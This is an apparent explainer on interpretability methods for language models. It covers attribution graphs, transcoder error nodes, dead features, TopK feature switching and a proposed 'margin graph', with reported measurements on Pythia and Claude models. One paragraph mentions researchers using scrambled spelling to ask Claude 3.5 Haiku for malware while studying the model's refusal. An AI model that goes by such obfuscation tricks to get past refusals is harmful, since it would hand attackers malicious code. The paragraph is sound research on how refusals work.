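The prediction $\hat y_\ell$ is never perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. For each graph, they therefore add the missing part of every MLP output as an error node. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and each feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. But an error node has no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends there.

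Researchers also remove nodes to keep graphs manageable. Ameisen and colleagues usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. A feature can therefore be missing from a graph for several reasons:

| Why the feature is missing | How to find out |
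|---|---|
| It is dead | Count its activations on a large sample |
| It is inactive on this prompt | Try related prompts, or intervene and run the model again |
| Pruning removed it | Rebuild the graph with less pruning |

### What dead features do to a graph

A dead feature's outgoing edges are all zero, so it adds nothing false to the graph. But if the layer represents a concept that the feature should have learned, either other features represent that concept or it ends up in the error node.

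Errors compound along a path. If 10% of the input to every node comes from error nodes, a seven-step path retains $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of its influence. If one of the seven layers has so few live features that its error share is 50%, the path retains only 27%.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from other sources. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to an error node. For one example prompt, they give these scores:

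| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but far less of the second graph traces back to the prompt. Longer paths in the second graph would explain this. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck.

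Ameisen and colleagues call the loss of a step "chain-breaking". With separate transcoders, their graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If one of these had died in training, the earlier features could still affect the later ones directly through the residual stream. But an error node would supply whatever the dead feature should have added, unless other features in that layer covered it.

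Cross-layer transcoders should be less sensitive to one layer with many dead features, because features from earlier layers can help reconstruct that layer's MLP output. The graph may then place a computation earlier than the model performs it. Ameisen and colleagues report a related problem on the Copenhagen prompt, where the cross-layer graph collapses the whole chain into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides how the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which the per-layer graph shows.

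Error nodes can also hide almost all of the computation on part of a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest this happened because the text was too unlike the training data. They also attribute part of the unexplained computation in general to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept.

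### Which effects researchers have measured

Dead features reduce the effective size of a dictionary, so we can reasonably expect them to increase the error nodes' share. Part of this argument has direct support, because Gao and colleagues saw worse reconstruction when most features died, and an error node is the reconstruction error on one prompt. The further claim that dead features lead to broken paths is an inference.

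Simon and colleagues write that variable death rates affect methods that chain dictionaries across layers, such as transcoders. They say this in one sentence of their discussion and don't measure any graph to support it. They add that mean-centering "may help".

Large error nodes are not enough to show that a layer has many dead features. The dictionaries that Karl Li trained for *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* have almost none, but they still leave about 11% of the variance unexplained at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and about 16% at layer 4.

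One way to measure the effect would be to switch off a random half of the live features in one layer, rebuild the graphs for a set of prompts, and compare their replacement scores. This would probably overstate the harm, because the remaining features would have adapted if the others had died during training. But it would show how strongly the graphs depend on that layer.

### Dead features in graphs without a prompt

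Dead features can appear directly in a graph that doesn't depend on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also compute "virtual weights" between features by taking the dot product of the later feature's encoder direction with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder directions for the layers in between. The formula doesn't include activations, so dead features get virtual weights too.

Many large virtual weights have no effect in practice, even between live features, because the two features never activate together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by including activations. For an earlier feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ with virtual weight $V_{ij}$, they compute

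$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\;V_{ij}.$$

The result is zero if feature $i$ is dead and undefined (0/0) if feature $j$ is dead, so dead features must be removed before the calculation. Rarely active features need a minimum count, as with correlations, because a single shared token can produce a strong connection.

The correction also hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their corrected weight is zero.

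### Inactive features that matter

The same problem affects graphs for single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues list inactive features among the main limitations of their method, which assumes that only active features are involved in a response. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph leaves them out by default.

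A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but finding such a feature among tens of millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method can find a live feature that is inactive on one of the prompts, but not a dead feature, which is inactive on both.

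They also suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that setting one other feature's activation to zero would make them active. Li's experiments show that such features are very common in TopK autoencoders.

### When removing one feature switches on another

Under TopK, a small change in pre-activations can cause a large change in activations. Suppose a dictionary keeps the two highest of three features. Removing a feature in the previous layer lowers feature 2's pre-activation by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged:

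| Feature | Pre-activation before | Pre-activation after | Activation before | Activation after | Usual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The edges give the right change in every pre-activation. But the usual prediction is wrong about features 2 and 3 because it assumes that the same features stay active. Its relative error (the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change) is 0.95, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

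Li measured how often this happens on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models, with each pair covering the residual stream at two neighbouring layers. Every dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 16 or 32 are active per token. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li set the earlier layer's active features to zero one at a time, each time recomputing the next layer and encoding it again.

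Removing a feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature's activation by only 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. When removing a feature changed the set, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives but applies TopK again after adding the predicted changes. With $a$ for the pre-activations, $\widehat{\Delta a}$ for their predicted changes, and $P$ for an operation that keeps only the features active beforehand, the two predictions are

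$$\hat z_{\text{usual}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta a}, \qquad \hat z_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(a + \widehat{\Delta a}\big).$$

In the table above, the margin graph would be exactly right. On the pair of autoencoders for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. On the other four pairs, the error fell from 0.77–0.80 to 0.03–0.13. Li proves that the prediction is exact if the block responds linearly to the intervention, so the remaining error comes from the block's nonlinear response.

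Most of the improvement comes from selecting features again, rather than from tracking inactive ones. Li tested a version that computed changes for every feature but compared them with the old cutoff. Its median error on the same pair, pooled across removals and reductions of 50% and 10%, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

Closeness to the cutoff alone doesn't reliably identify which inactive features will switch on. Even when Li specified how many would switch on, choosing those closest to the cutoff was right only 43% of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3% of the time. Combining the two measures, as the margin graph does, was right 85% of the time.

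The size of the problem depends on the selection rule. With a pair of ReLU autoencoders, removing a feature made some other feature cross zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change, and the usual prediction had an error of only 0.075. A ReLU feature switches on gradually from zero, whereas a TopK feature jumps to about the level of the cutoff. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, also causes a jump, but Li didn't test a JumpReLU pair.

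Dead features can't be the main cause of these errors. Li's own autoencoders had almost no dead features, yet removing a feature changed the active set in 92% of cases, and the usual prediction had an error of 0.842, higher than on any public pair.

A strong intervention might also activate a feature that is dead on ordinary text, because the intervention can produce model activations that ordinary text never does. If the feature never learned anything useful, its activation would be hard to interpret, so it would make sense to check the features that switch on after an intervention against the list of dead ones.

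The margin graph's advantage shrinks when several features change together. When Li removed all 16 active features in the earlier layer of the main Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the usual prediction's 0.631. Averaging the derivatives at five points along the intervention and then selecting again lowered that error to 0.124.

### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of output

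Predicting the next layer's features more accurately did not help predict the model's output. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement with prompts such as "The doctor behind the tables", where the next verb should be singular. Li measured the output as the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

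Li inserted each method's predicted activations at layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the change in this difference with the change that the real intervention caused. These are the average errors over the 4,893 interventions with a large enough effect:

| Prediction | Average error in logits |
|---|---|
| Usual graph | 0.146 |
| Usual graph plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
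| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change. Li attributes this to features that switch on and off, which exaggerate the change in the model's activations. In the three-feature example, the pre-activations barely change, but one decoder direction drops out of the reconstruction and another replaces it. If the two directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by 2.9, even though the model's activation may have changed very little.

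On the public TopK pairs, the features that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. Li's test inserted the new features but kept the old reconstruction error, so the excess remained.

Another of Li's experiments supports this explanation. Li predicted features two layers ahead by decoding the predicted changes at the middle layer and passing them on. Even with the exact feature changes at the middle layer, the error was 0.996, about as bad as predicting no change. Passing the derivative through both blocks without decoding in between gave an error of 0.053. The exact feature changes were therefore of little use without the change in the reconstruction error.

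This also matters for error nodes, which have no incoming edges. A graph therefore treats them as fixed during an intervention, but in these TopK autoencoders the reconstruction error clearly changes. The result on the model's output covers only one task and one pair of autoencoders. Li planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence, but dropped it because the model preferred the right token on only 44% of the practice prompts.

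### What to report and what to run again

Every published graph should come with the number of live features in each layer and the share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained there:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

For a transcoder, $x_t$ is the real MLP output, $\hat x_t$ is the prediction, and $\bar x$ is the average output. Subtracting the average in the denominator matters in layers with a large mean activation. If the mean is eight times the spread, a dictionary that reproduces only the mean has an error of about 1.5% of the activations' squared length but explains none of the variance.

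The number of live features and the variance explained are both necessary, because one dictionary can have more live features than another and still explain less variance, as the elastic net did on Llama. Computing the reconstruction error on the prompt itself also helps, because a dictionary that works well on ordinary text can fail on text like the scrambled malware request. If a path stops at a layer with few live features and a large error, the graph can't show whether the model's computation starts there.

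A graph's predictions also need testing on the model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first feature. When they applied the same changes to the original model and to the version with transcoders and error nodes, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

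For a few interventions, running the model again is the obvious choice. In Li's test on an A100 graphics processor, recomputing the next layer for 48 interventions at one position took 2.93 milliseconds, while building and using the margin graph took 10.3. After rerunning the model, researchers should reapply the full selection rule and record every feature that switched on or off, including those without a node in the original graph.

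The new run should also let the attention patterns change. Ameisen and colleagues keep them fixed in their interventions, which makes the results easier to compare with the graph but leaves out any effect a feature has on where the model attends. Running the model both ways shows how large that effect is.
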